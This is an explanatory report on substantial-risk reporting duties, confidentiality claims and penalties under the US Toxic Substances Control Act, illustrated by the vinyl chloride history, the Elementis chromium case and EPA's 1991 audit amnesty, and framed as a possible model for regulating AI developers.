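# Substantial-risk reporting and confidentiality claims under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, and their use as a model for AI

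## Why the law makes chemical companies report what they learn

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main United States law on industrial chemicals. Congress passed it in 1976 and overhauled it in 2016, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carries it out. EPA can restrict or ban a chemical under the Act, but first it has to find out what the chemical does, and the people most likely to know work for the company that sells it. The Act therefore requires companies to report serious risks they learn of, lets EPA make them run tests, and limits what they may keep secret. These rules are a possible model for laws on artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers, like chemical makers, are usually the first to test their own products.

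A chemical maker learns of dangers early because it employs toxicologists and because its own workers often breathe the substance at higher concentrations than anyone else. Telling a regulator can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, while staying silent carries little risk as long as nobody outside the company knows there is anything to ask about.

Before the Act passed, Environmental Law Reporter's *In Anticipation* (1976), a comparison of the House and Senate bills, questioned whether companies should have to test their own products for defects that might keep those products off the market, and called this a "severe conflict of interest". Government auditors had already found that makers of insecticides and drugs were testing inadequately under other laws. But research for two Senate subcommittees had found that independent and government laboratories also did inadequate work, so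 giving them the job would not easily have solved the problem. Congress left the burden on industry. The Act's statement of policy, which appears in Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2016), a marked-up copy of the statute, makes those who manufacture and process a chemical responsible for developing information on its effects.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the American industry's trade body, set a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for the gas in workplace air. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, traces what companies learned after that. It draws heavily on internal papers that the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner cited in their 2002 book *Deceit and Denial*.

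In May 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote to B.F. Goodrich, another vinyl chloride producer, that working full time in air with 500 ppm of the chemical would cause "appreciable injury." Dow published animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended an exposure limit of 50 ppm, but the limit stayed at 500 ppm. In 1964 Goodrich's physician John Creech found four workers with a rare, very painful disease that destroys bone in the fingers. The company's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to find out "as quietly as possible" whether workers there had it too.

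The evidence linking vinyl chloride to cancer came from Italy. In 1970 P. L. Viola, a company doctor, told a cancer congress in Houston that rats breathing 30,000 ppm of the chemical had developed tumours. European producers then helped to pay for a much larger set of experiments led by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. By November 1972 his team had found liver and kidney cancers in animals breathing 250 ppm, half the level allowed in American workplaces. US companies learned of this under a secrecy agreement with the European sponsors. PBS's *The Program* reproduces an October 1972 memo containing a pledge to hold the information "strictly in confidence" until the Europeans consented to its release.

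In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace health, publicly requested all information relevant to the hazards of vinyl chloride. When industry representatives met NIOSH that July, they mentioned Viola's result at 30,000 ppm but left out Maltoni's at 250 ppm, the one relevant to conditions in their plants.

Six months later, on 22 January 1974, Goodrich told the government that it was investigating the deaths of three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. All three had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that killed perhaps two dozen people a year nationwide. A trade-press report from the time, now in the ToxicDocs archive, credited Goodrich as the first firm to voluntarily notify NIOSH of a serious health problem. Once regulators knew, they acted quickly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration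 heard from Maltoni in February, cut the exposure limit to 50 ppm in April and lowered it to 1 ppm some months later.

Soffritti and colleagues attribute the long silence to the fact that executives, not toxicologists, made the decisions. Company toxicologists had repeatedly recommended lower limits, but executives treated the matter as a business question. A lower limit would have raised costs, and publicity threatened the market for PVC food packaging. The companies also worried about liability. Trade association minutes from January 1973, also on the PBS page, record a discussion of whether to stop selling vinyl chloride as an aerosol propellant, because that market was small and the potential for product liability claims was "unlimited". The companies were thus already using the information to protect themselves while hairdressers, who worked with such sprays, had no access to it.

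Concealment does not fully explain this history. Maltoni presented early results at a symposium in Bologna in April 1973, but no regulator seems to have noticed. NIOSH had also asked the right question, and according to Soffritti and colleagues an answer was compulsory, but the request did not produce the document that mattered. For industrial chemicals, companies had no standing duty to report such a result to a named official without being asked.

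Accounts differ on how much the vinyl chloride crisis shaped the Act. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by retired EPA managers and other specialists, links the reporting duty directly to the worry that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, and gives vinyl chloride as an example. Markowitz and Rosner go further, describing the crisis as the impetus for more assertive efforts to get the law through, in a passage quoted in EcoWatch's *Battle Lines Are Drawn as Congress Reforms the 40-Year-Old Toxic Substances Control* (2016). A 1977 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, attributes the "greatest impetus" more broadly to a run of recent disasters and the press reports of them, and lists vinyl chloride with mercury, arsenic and asbestos.

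Vinyl chloride probably helped to move a stalled bill, and it gave the reporting clause its clearest justification, but Congress was already considering such a law. President Nixon had proposed one in February 1971, three years before the Louisville deaths became known, and both chambers passed bills in 1972 and again in 1973 but could not reconcile them. Kahan (1978), in *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, shows that the drafters modelled the reporting duty on similar duties in the consumer product and motor vehicle safety laws.

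Chemical companies disagreed about the need for a law. Dow's general counsel told a House subcommittee that none was needed, while the president of Rohm and Haas, which was then in litigation over workers' deaths from another chemical, supported one of the stricter Senate bills. Dow estimated that a law would cost industry $2 billion a year. EPA's highest estimate was $141.5 million, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reviewed the competing studies and felt "least uncomfortable" with $100 million to $200 million. The most contested issue was EPA's power to hold new chemicals off the market. The trade association supported the resulting compromise, according to the White House file on the bill, Cannon (1976), in *S. 3149*. On 28 September 1976 the Senate approved the compromise 73 to 6 and the House approved it 360 to 35. President Ford signed it on 11 October.

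### What the Act covers

TSCA applies to companies that manufacture, process or distribute chemical substances, including solvents, dyes, plastics, paints and cleaning products. Importing counts as manufacturing. The law does not cover substances made for use as pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, tobacco or nuclear materials, because other laws cover them.

The Act uses a list, the TSCA Inventory, to separate new chemicals from existing ones. EPA compiled it in the late 1970s, and the first version held more than 60,000 chemicals then in American commerce. Any substance not on the Inventory is "new", and its maker must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production. The notice need not contain test data, so EPA's scientists developed ways to predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. Auer and colleagues count these methods among the programme's achievements.

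The term "existing" describes a chemical's legal status and does not mean that the chemical is safe. The chemicals on the first Inventory were there because companies were already making or selling them. In his signing statement, Ford acknowledged that only a few of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce had ever been tested for long-term effects.

Three more terms recur in administering the Act. *Hazard* is the harm a substance can do, such as causing liver cancer. *Exposure* is how much of it reaches people or the environment, by what route and for how long. *Risk* is how likely and how severe that harm is, given the exposure that actually occurs. Vinyl chloride was the same hazard to everyone at Goodrich, but the seven cases of liver angiosarcoma that Creech eventually identified there were all among "pot cleaners", men who had greater exposure because the company lowered them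 into reactor tanks to chip residue off the walls. The distinction matters for reporting because a toxicity study on its own establishes a hazard, while the Act's duties and powers mostly depend on risk.

### Three provisions and an invented solvent

Under section 8(e), a manufacturer, processor or distributor must inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The duty doesn't apply if the company actually knows that EPA already has the information. When nobody has the information, section 4 lets EPA require companies to test a chemical and submit the results. Section 14 governs what EPA may keep from the public.

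Suppose a company makes K-40, a solvent that garages use to degrease metal parts and that has been on the Inventory for decades. The company pays a laboratory to expose rats to the vapour for 90 days, and the rats given the middle dose develop liver damage. The company also has air measurements from a customer's garage, where the concentration is not far below that dose. Together, this evidence of hazard and exposure points to a risk for people who use the solvent every day. If the evidence meets the threshold in EPA's guidance, section 8(e) requires the company to report it to EPA.

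EPA's toxicologists learn from the notice what 90 days of K-40 does to a rat's liver, but not whether a lifetime of exposure causes cancer or what K-40 does in pregnancy, because nobody has run those studies. As Kahan explains, section 8(e) does not compel companies to search for information, so a company that has never commissioned a cancer study has none to submit. On its own, the duty to report might even make cautious managers less willing to look for risks.

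Section 4 fills that gap by letting EPA require the makers of K-40 to carry out the missing studies if the agency finds that the solvent may present an unreasonable risk, that existing information is insufficient to judge its effects and that testing is necessary. EPA can also require testing without any sign of harm if companies produce a chemical in substantial quantities and enough of it reaches people or the environment. EPA would probably use the first route here, because the company's own notice gives it grounds to suspect a risk.

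The company then files its results and marks as confidential its customers' names, its production process and the exact chemical identity of K-40. Section 14 protects such trade secrets and commercial information, which practitioners call confidential business information (CBI). It gives much weaker protection to health and safety studies, which the Act defines to include their underlying data. The findings about the rats should therefore become public, normally through ChemView, EPA's online database, while the customer list stays in EPA's files.

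Whether to disclose the chemical's name is a harder question. EPA has long accepted generic names in the public versions of some documents, so that outsiders can read the data without learning a commercial secret. But a garage owner who reads that "a halogenated solvent" damages rats' livers cannot tell whether it is the solvent used in the garage.

None of these steps takes K-40 off the market. To restrict it, EPA would have to use its separate power under section 6 to regulate existing chemicals. For most of the Act's history, that power was very hard to use.

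### The amendments of 2016

In 1989 EPA issued a rule to ban and phase out almost all uses of asbestos, but a court overturned it. According to Auer and colleagues, EPA's leaders and lawyers concluded that the analysis needed to prove a rule imposed "the least burdensome requirements" threatened to stifle any future regulation of existing chemicals.

The information provisions also had problems. EPA struggled to make companies carry out new tests, and GAO repeatedly criticised the results. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) was subtitled "Legislative Changes Could Make the Act More Effective". State officials could not see confidential data that EPA held, and many people outside industry thought companies claimed secrecy far too broadly. Environmental groups pressed for reform, and NRDC's *Congress Must Protect People from Toxic Chemicals Known to Cause Harm* used vinyl chloride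 as its example of a known danger that still called for new legislation.

Congress responded with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, named after a New Jersey senator who had campaigned for reform. The Republican-controlled House and Senate passed the final bill on 24 May and 7 June 2016, respectively, and President Obama signed it on 22 June. A staff memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026) hearing describes it as the first major overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act and notes its bipartisan support.

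The *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016) lets EPA require tests by order, where previously it had to write a regulation. EPA must also make a finding on each new chemical before the manufacturer may begin production. Under the old law, a company could generally start production if EPA did not act within the review period. The Act also requires EPA to review existing chemicals systematically, forbids it to consider costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and changes the rules on confidentiality claims.

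Congress could still limit EPA's power to require testing. In January 2026 a House subcommittee took up a draft bill that would make EPA justify each testing requirement with more specific findings, and would end its power to require tests on behalf of other federal agencies.

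## Deciding whether information must be reported

Nobody at EPA knows that the rat study exists, so the maker of K-40 must first decide for itself whether the law requires it to report the study.

The test in section 8(e) is a single sentence with four key phrases: "obtains", "reasonably supports the conclusion", "substantial risk", and the exception for a company with "actual knowledge" that EPA is already "adequately informed". EPA acknowledges that this wording calls for judgment, and it has published interpretations since 1978. The main one is now *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), which keeps much of the 1978 text. EPA also answers frequent practical questions on its page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*. The guidance does not bind companies, but EPA takes it into account when enforcing the law.

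### When a company "obtains" information

A company obtains information when it first possesses it or knows of it, and EPA treats the company as knowing whatever a prudent person in the same position would know. The company also obtains information when any officer or employee capable of appreciating it has it. If a toxicologist at K-40's maker reads the report on the rats' livers, the company has obtained that report, even if no executive reads it.

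Such employees also owe the duty personally. The company can relieve them of it by setting up and publicising an internal procedure. Under EPA's 2003 guidance, the company should use this procedure to tell staff what to submit and to whom, warn them of the federal penalties, and inform them in writing whether it passed their report to EPA. If it did not, it should tell them of their protected right to go to EPA themselves. The officials in charge of reporting stay personally liable even when the company has such a procedure.

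Section 8(e) does not require anyone to search for information, but negligence and deliberate avoidance are no excuse. Contract laboratories and consultants have no duty to report unless they themselves make, process or distribute chemicals, so a laboratory that only tests chemicals can leave the reporting of alarming results to its client.

### How strong the evidence must be

EPA reads "reasonably supports" to mean that the evidence should reliably attribute the effect to the chemical, but a company should not wait for proof that the risk is substantial. Controlled studies such as animal experiments, studies of disease in groups of people (epidemiology) and environmental monitoring often meet this standard, as do medical surveys and reports of illness among workers or consumers. When a result comes from tests on cells, a company may consider whether other evidence supports it.

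EPA wants reports of even a single cancer, birth defect or death in a human if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Milder signs can also warrant a report when combined. The guidance gives the example of exposed workers who feel dizzy while preliminary experiments show neurological damage.

Preliminary results can be reportable because long studies can produce warnings before they end. In a cancer study, researchers often kill some of the animals partway through to examine them. If those animals have significantly more benign tumours than the untreated ones, EPA expects a report, since benign tumours may turn malignant and can themselves be dangerous. Maltoni's 1972 findings on vinyl chloride were similar early results.

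A company also may not withhold a study because it doubts that results in rats predict effects in people. EPA wants companies to keep the decision to report separate from any judgment about whether the results apply to humans. However, a computer model of how a chemical spreads is not reportable on its own, and a company does not have to do a risk assessment to find out what its data mean.

### Weighing the effect against the exposure

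EPA defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of the seriousness of the effect and "the fact or probability ...". The usefulness of the chemical and the cost of restricting it do not affect whether a risk counts as substantial.

The two factors do not always carry equal weight. EPA considers cancer, birth defects, genetic mutation, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation so serious that exposure hardly matters, as long as the chemical is in commerce. A company that finds tumours in its rats therefore cannot withhold the finding on the ground that few people handle the chemical. Exposure would be hard for the company to judge anyway, because a manufacturer may know little about what its customers' customers do with a product.

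For less serious effects, the company has to consider how much exposure there is or could be, given production levels, typical uses, disposal and how long the substance persists. EPA's frequent questions include numbers for one common type of experiment, which measures the single dose that kills half the animals:

| Lethal dose by mouth (mg per kg of body weight) | Lethal dose on the skin (mg per kg) | Lethal concentration in air over four hours (ppm) | What the company should do |
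|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Below 200 | Below 200 | Report without weighing exposure |
| 50 to 500 | 200 to 2,000 | 200 to 5,000 | Weigh exposure |
| Above 500 | Above 2,000 | Above 5,000 | No report for lethality |

Few other effects have such clear cut-offs. EPA wants companies to consider reporting all harm to reproduction or development, even if it is reversible, but it rarely considers small changes in liver or kidney weight important on their own.

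Under the separate test for environmental contamination, the company must know that the chemical causes serious harm, the contamination must be widespread and "previously unsuspected", and significant exposure must have happened or be substantially likely. Companies do not have to report contamination at or below an official safety benchmark, such as a drinking water limit.

### What EPA already knows

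The last part of the sentence gives companies a defence, as the Environmental Appeals Board, which hears appeals in EPA's enforcement cases, explained in *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015). EPA first has to show that the information was reportable. The company can then escape liability by proving it knew that EPA already had the information.

EPA has widened this defence by announcing in advance what it considers itself to know. Under the 2003 guidance, a company need not report information that:

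- comes entirely from an EPA study, an official publication of another federal agency, a scientific journal or database, or the American news media
- came up at a public scientific conference in the United States, if EPA sponsored the conference or a journal or database cites the information within 90 days
- the company must report to EPA under another law, or to a state that runs a programme on EPA's behalf, within set time limits
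- concerns contamination that the company must promptly report under another federal law, or that turned up during an authorised clean-up
- concerns contamination at a site under the control of another company with its own duty to report, or at a foreign site from which it is unlikely to reach the United States
- corroborates a well-established serious adverse effect

Information from news reports is exempt because a company that reads about a competitor's research in a newspaper can't judge the result without the study itself, so the duty to report falls on the competitor. Industry also asked EPA to exempt anything reported to a state or local authority. EPA refused, because such reports might not reach it in time. It also refused to exempt contaminated products reported to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which considers only consumer safety, not factories or the environment.

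### Three cases

The company obtained the K-40 study when its toxicologist received the results. The study is reliable evidence because it is a controlled animal experiment that links the vapour to liver damage. Exposure matters unless the damage is severe enough to count as serious incapacitation, and the air in a customer's garage comes close to the harmful dose. The company should therefore file a report if EPA has no earlier report of the effect. It would have a stronger case for not reporting if K-40 never left a sealed reactor, though that argument would fail if the rats had developed tumours.

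Now suppose that K-40 has been known for years to damage the liver, and the company tests the urine of mechanics who use it. The levels are far higher than anyone expected because the solvent passes through their gloves. These results would be reportable because they reveal new information about exposure, even though the hazard was already known. Results within the range that a national health survey had already recorded would not be reportable.

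The same reasoning applies if K-40 turns up in drinking wells near the factory. EPA treats contamination data as specific to a site, so finding a well-known pollutant in one place does not corroborate finding it in another. A small spill may not need a report if the company cleaned it up before it spread. Routine measurements of a regulated substance in workplace air usually don't need one either, because the exposure is expected.

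In the third case, the company repeats its rat study and finds the same liver damage. If it used the same strain of rat and the same route of exposure, and saw harm only at the same dose or a higher one, the study corroborates a known effect and the company does not have to report it. It should report the study if the damage appears at a significantly lower dose, much sooner or in a more serious form. It should also report the study if the damage appears in mice when only rats had shown it before, or after skin exposure when the earlier animals had inhaled the vapour.

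EPA uses the word "corroborate" oddly. Under its guidance, a mouse study with the same result as a rat study counts as new information, although most scientists would say it corroborates the rat study. The Environmental Appeals Board pointed out that the reverse also happens. If one mouse study finds malignant tumours and a second finds only benign ones, the second counts as corroborative even though it partly contradicts the first.

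### Elementis and the chromium workers

The Board had to apply this definition to hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal that causes lung cancer in workers who inhale it. EPA had classified it as a known carcinogen in 1984, and manufacturers had been modernising their plants since the 1950s to reduce dust. In 1998 a trade group that included Elementis Chromium commissioned the epidemiologist Kenneth Mundt to study the remaining risk in modern plants. The group did so largely because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering a lower exposure limit.

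Mundt's study cost about $500,000 and covered two plants in the United States and two in Germany. At about the same time, Herman Gibb, an EPA scientist, was studying workers at a plant in Baltimore. Both studies found that lung cancer increased with cumulative exposure, which is the concentration in the air multiplied by the time a person works in it. Gibb's study, published in 2000, found a statistically significant increase at a cumulative exposure of 15.6 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mundt's found one only at 325, about twenty times higher.

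Joel Barnhart, an official at Elementis, received Mundt's final report on 8 October 2002 and decided that the company did not have to send it to EPA. Barnhart saw no effect in it that was "especially unexpected or much greater than expected", but had not checked the statute or EPA's guidance and did not consult anyone else at the company.

OSHA had publicly asked for this kind of data two months earlier, but Elementis did not send the agency the study either. Over the next few years the company repeatedly criticised OSHA's reliance on Gibb's work without mentioning that it had Mundt's. A public interest group gave OSHA a copy near the end of the proceedings, after the deadline for comments. EPA learned of the study from the Washington Post in 2006, issued a subpoena in August 2008 and received the report that November, six years after Elementis did.

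In 2013 an administrative law judge at EPA fined Elementis $2,571,800 for 2,211 days of violation, including a 10 per cent increase for bad faith. The judge accepted that chromium's link to lung cancer was already known, but concluded that the relationship between dose and cancer in modern plants was not well established and that the Mundt study had better exposure data than the Gibb study.

On appeal, Elementis argued that the only reportable information in the 153-page report was the single sentence stating its conclusion, and that EPA already knew this from Gibb. The Board rejected this argument. It reasoned that the data, methods and analysis behind a conclusion support it, so the duty covered the whole study. Congress had also considered a version of the clause that required companies to report only the risk, but chose the word "information" instead. On the statute alone, the Board would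 have upheld the finding against Elementis.

Elementis won because of EPA's guidance. Since 1991, EPA had told companies that they did not have to report corroborative studies, and that a study was not corroborative if it found harm at a lower dose than before. EPA's enforcement lawyers argued that Mundt's study had found such harm, because his subjects had worked for longer and so must have breathed air containing less chromium each day. Mundt testified for Elementis and disputed this calculation, as did Gibb, who had by then left EPA for a consulting firm. Gibb called EPA's chart of average exposures "grossly misleading", and the judge had already refused to rely on it.

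The remaining argument was that Mundt's study was valuable because it reduced uncertainty about the relationship between dose and cancer. The Board answered with the standard distinction between hazard and risk. Lung cancer is an adverse effect, but its frequency at each dose, or among workers in modern plants, is not. Because EPA had written its exemption in terms of adverse effects, information could be new, different and useful and still be exempt, as long as it did not show a more serious effect than the known one or a different kind of effect. In March 2015 the Board reversed the decision and cancelled the penalty.

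### A violation that continues every day

Elementis had also argued that EPA sued too late. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, and EPA filed its complaint in September 2010, almost eight years after the company received the study. Elementis said that because the law requires companies to inform EPA "immediately", any violation was complete once the time for immediate reporting had passed in 2002.

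The Board disagreed. The company "shall" report "unless" it knows that EPA has the information, and the Board read these words as creating a duty that lasts until the company reports or learns that EPA has the information. "Immediately" conveys urgency and does not end the duty. Each day without a report is a new violation with its own five-year limitations period, so EPA had until November 2013 to file. Since the Board found no liability, it did not have to decide whether a penalty could cover all six years without a report.

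*Environmental Appeals Board Decision in the Elementis Case*, a commentary by Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises chemical companies, objects that the result is essentially unlimited liability. Its example is DuPont, which EPA pursued over information the company had allegedly held for some twenty years. Limitation periods exist because witnesses forget and documents disappear. The commentary also relies on a 2013 case in which the Supreme Court refused to delay the start of the limitation period until the government discovers a fraud, and argues that EPA, too, has the power to investigate for itself.

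The Board's reading still seems better for a duty of this kind. If the period ran from the first day a company failed to report, a company that hid a study for five years would be safe from a penalty, and EPA is unlikely to investigate a study it doesn't know exists. A company can also stop the violations at any time by submitting the study.

### What the exception leaves out

Four of the five scientists who testified in the Elementis case agreed that Mundt's study added useful information for judging the cancer risk, while the fifth, Gibb, thought it added nothing new. The study covered modern plants, had fuller data on smoking, and left out the short-term workers whose inclusion had raised questions about Gibb's results.

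It is less clear that Mundt's study would have changed any decision. When OSHA saw it, the agency doubted that it would learn more from a quantitative analysis about the risk at low exposures, which was the risk that mattered for the new limit. OSHA also had an industry consultant's reanalysis of Gibb's data, which suggested that leaving out the short-term workers made little difference. But OSHA formed its view of Mundt's study late in the process, after years of hearing Elementis criticise the rival evidence.

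The exception has a more general weakness, because it exempts studies of a known effect unless they make that effect look worse, even if they measure it more precisely or make the chemical look less dangerous. Mundt's report suggested that chromium might not cause lung cancer below a certain level, whereas EPA assumes that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk unless data show otherwise. Evidence on whether such a level exists could matter a great deal to both sides.

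Asking only for bad news makes sense for an early warning system, but estimating the size of a risk takes all the studies, including the reassuring ones. Under the exception, a company may submit only the corroborative studies that suit it. EPA can demand existing studies under other parts of section 8, but it has to know what to ask for. A general request does not always work. OSHA did not get Mundt's report through its 2002 request, and NIOSH did not get Maltoni's results through its 1973 request.

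Reporting costs a company little compared with the research. In *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, its 2026 filing to justify collecting these notices, EPA estimates that an electronic notice takes about 50 hours of staff time and costs about $5,100. That is roughly one per cent of the price of Mundt's study. The stronger objection is that EPA would have to read much more. Keller and Heckman warn that a narrower exemption could suddenly make many exempt reports reportable. EPA itself decided in the early 1990s that not all information helps a regulator.

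Elementis also argued that a duty to report confirmatory studies would discourage companies from doing them. The Board replied that Congress had accepted this when it wrote the law. It also suspected that companies worry far more about having to report a new danger than about reporting further evidence of a known one.

The Board suggested that EPA narrow the exemption by excluding either epidemiological studies or all cancer studies from it. The first option seems more promising. EPA had drafted its examples with animal tests in mind, where species, doses and routes of exposure are easy to compare. Knowledge from studies of people builds up gradually across different groups of workers, so a second or third study can be useful even when the effect is well known. According to Keller and Heckman, EPA could make such a change without formal rulemaking, but it would apply only to future cases.

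### The promised new guidance

EPA has not yet made that change. Its web page *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA*, last updated in July 2025, still directs companies to the 2003 text, a 2005 correction, and papers from 1978 and 1991.

When EPA consulted nine businesses and trade bodies on the cost of reporting, 3M said that parts of the guidance were confusing and outdated. EPA conceded in its 2026 filing that the documents are out of date and promised to publish a single updated draft for comment that year. It said the draft would cover how to report results from "new approach methodologies", which are ways of testing chemicals without live animals, and how much hazard and exposure it takes to make contamination reportable when there is no emergency.

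EPA's guidance has gaps on both cell tests and contamination. The 2003 guidance lets companies look for supporting evidence before they report a test on cells, but it does not specify how much they need. This omission will affect more decisions as cell tests replace animal studies. For contamination, companies asked EPA as early as 1993 for "bright lines" and a decision tree, but EPA mainly gave them a list of benchmarks.

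In April 2026 EPA (2026) announced that it had asked the White House budget office to renew its approval to collect the notices. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported that lawyers saw the comment period as a chance to clear up ambiguities. In May Keller and Heckman (2026) told clients that the draft guidance was still in progress, and EPA does not appear to have published it by early December. The last revision took about 12 years. EPA suspended its instructions on contamination in 1991, proposed new ones in 1993 and again in 1995, and finished in 2003.

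The draft may also leave the Elementis problem unaddressed, because the exception for corroborative information is not among the subjects EPA has said it will cover.

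## Filing on time, and the penalties for not filing

If K-40's maker concludes that the rat study is reportable, it must send EPA a written notice within 30 calendar days of obtaining the information. Time the company spends deciding whether to report counts toward the 30 days.

EPA does not prescribe a form for the notice, but the company must state that it is submitting it under section 8(e), identify the chemical, describe the nature and extent of the risk, and give the source of the supporting data. The person reporting signs the notice and adds a job title and contact details. Nearly all companies now file electronically, and they must if they claim anything in the notice is confidential. EPA wants a separate notice for each chemical because it finds bundled notices hard to track. The company has 30 days to report any further reportable results it obtains later, or to answer questions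 from EPA, unless EPA allows more time.

Small companies are not exempt, and neither are companies that make a chemical only for export or research. But according to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, an archived web page, a company that has stopped making, processing and selling a chemical does not have to report what it learns about the chemical afterwards. If K-40's maker dropped the solvent and then found liver disease among its retired workers, it would not have to report the finding. EPA encourages companies to send such information voluntarily, as a "For Your Information" notice, but it receives only about five of these a year from all sources.

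The internal procedures that relieve employees of their personal duty to report also suit EPA, which prefers one considered notice from a company to several hasty ones from individual employees. The drawback is that a few company officials then decide for everyone whether to report, as a single official did at Elementis. The main safeguard is the employees' right to report to EPA themselves.

### From "immediately" to 30 days

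Section 8(e) requires reporting "immediately", but Congress left EPA to decide what that meant. EPA set a limit of 15 days, then extended it to 30 in its 2003 guidance.

The argument for prompt reporting is that EPA cannot warn anyone about dangers it doesn't know about. In its 2026 filing, EPA wrote that without immediate reports its ability to respond to new risks would be "severely impeded, if not completely thwarted".

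The argument for allowing more time is that deciding whether to report takes work. EPA allows 50 hours of work per notice, of which 45 are for managers to review and evaluate the data, four are for training and about one is for record-keeping. The review alone would take one person more than a working week, and the company may also have to ask the laboratory questions. A shorter deadline would probably lead to more late notices, or more notices filed without careful review.

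Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise, because the most damaging delays were far longer. American vinyl chloride producers kept Maltoni's results from the government for about a year, and Elementis held its study for six years. Setting a fixed deadline probably matters more than whether it is 15 or 30 days, since it gives both the company's staff and EPA's lawyers a date to work with.

A different rule applies to emergencies. If a tank of K-40 bursts and the solvent threatens people nearby, the company must call EPA or the National Response Center, a 24-hour federal hotline, as soon as it finds out.

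EPA has published two different deadlines for reporting contamination that is not an emergency. The archived page allows 90 days, while the agency's frequent questions allow 30 days for a report to EPA under section 8(e), and 90 days only for reports that a company already owes under another programme. A careful company would work to the shorter deadline.

### How EPA calculates a penalty

EPA sets penalties for late and missing notices under its *Enforcement Response Policy for Reporting and Recordkeeping Rules and Requirements* (1999). In January 2025 it began replacing this and several other policies with a single document, the *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025). So far EPA has written only the part on section 6 restrictions, and it told its staff to keep using the older policies for everything else.

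The calculation starts with a base penalty, which depends on how late the notice is and what kind of information it contains. The 1999 policy gives these amounts for violations after 30 January 1997:

| | Human data, emergencies, or silence that directly interferes with EPA's response to a serious danger | Animal studies and environmental or workplace monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days late | $11,000 | $6,600 |
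| More than 30 days late, or never filed | $27,500 | $18,700 |

EPA adjusts the amounts for inflation, and by 2004 the highest had reached $32,500.

The penalty grows with each day that the report is late. For a base penalty *B* and a delay of *d* days, the ordinary formula is *B* + (*d* − 1) × *B*/30, so each further month adds roughly one more base penalty. If EPA's chemicals office finds in writing that the failure to report disrupted the agency's ability to deal with an imminent hazard, a substantial endangerment or an unreasonable risk, the formula is *B* × *d*. The policy limits the number of days that count for the other reporting duties in section 8, but not for section 8(e).

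Suppose K-40's maker withholds its rat study for a year. Under the ordinary formula and the 1999 amounts, it would owe about $246,000. Under the severe formula, which also uses the higher base penalty, it would owe just over $10 million. Most of the penalty therefore depends on whether EPA can show that not having the study impeded its work, which is hard to prove when EPA never saw the study.

EPA can raise the penalty if the company has earlier violations, and can raise or lower it by 15 per cent depending on the company's attitude. Knowing or wilful violations can also lead to criminal charges, but EPA reserves these for the most serious misconduct.

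Since there is no limit on the number of days counted, a manager who finds an old study faces a larger penalty the longer earlier managers kept it. Under the ordinary formula, the penalty for a five-year-old animal study would be about $1.2 million, which gives the manager a reason to keep it hidden. EPA tries to offset this incentive with discounts. A company that comes forward voluntarily gets 25 per cent off, or 50 per cent if it does so within 30 days of having reason to believe that it broke the law. Under a separate audit policy, it can avoid this penalty entirely if it meets nine conditions. The discounts are no longer available once EPA has announced an inspection or opened an investigation.

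### The Compliance Audit Program

EPA had seen this problem on a large scale around 1990, in enforcement cases against companies that had explained away alarming results. Some companies found tumours in rats, weighed them against everything else they knew about the chemical, decided the risk was probably small and filed nothing. Others dismissed birth defects because the mothers had also been ill, or ignored serious effects because the chemical was still in development and they believed nobody was exposed to it.

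Companies responded that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but in February 1991 it announced a one-time amnesty of sorts from the penalties in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

A company that joined agreed to search its files and submit every study it should already have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA would seek no further penalty for reporting those studies late. The protection did not cover studies that the company found but wrongly decided not to submit. EPA also warned companies that did not join that it intended to pursue violations actively.

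The original terms treated every submission as a violation of the Act and gave companies until October 1991 to finish. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) softened both terms in April. Companies now neither admitted nor denied a violation, and all of a company's submissions would count as one earlier offence if it broke the rule again. The deadline moved to February 1992, with extensions for companies with many records. EPA also promised a reporting guide based on about 150 past cases, and its scientists agreed to review difficult examples from the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

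The programme's penalties were low. It capped a company's total penalty at $1 million, whereas under the 1999 formula a single animal study that was five years late before 1997 would have cost more than that. EPA worried that companies would protect themselves with a "data dump", sending in everything they had, and the cap made this more tempting. A company reached the cap with 67 human studies or 167 others, and paid nothing for any further studies.

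By 1996, 123 companies had settled. Several paid the full $1 million, so each must have submitted at least 67 studies, or at least 167 if none concerned humans. Some of these studies were probably not reportable, because paying $6,000 to submit a doubtful study was cheaper than arguing about it. Even so, EPA had published its interpretation of the law in 1978, and 13 years later large companies with their own toxicologists and lawyers still held dozens of studies that they chose to submit and pay penalties on rather than continue to withhold.

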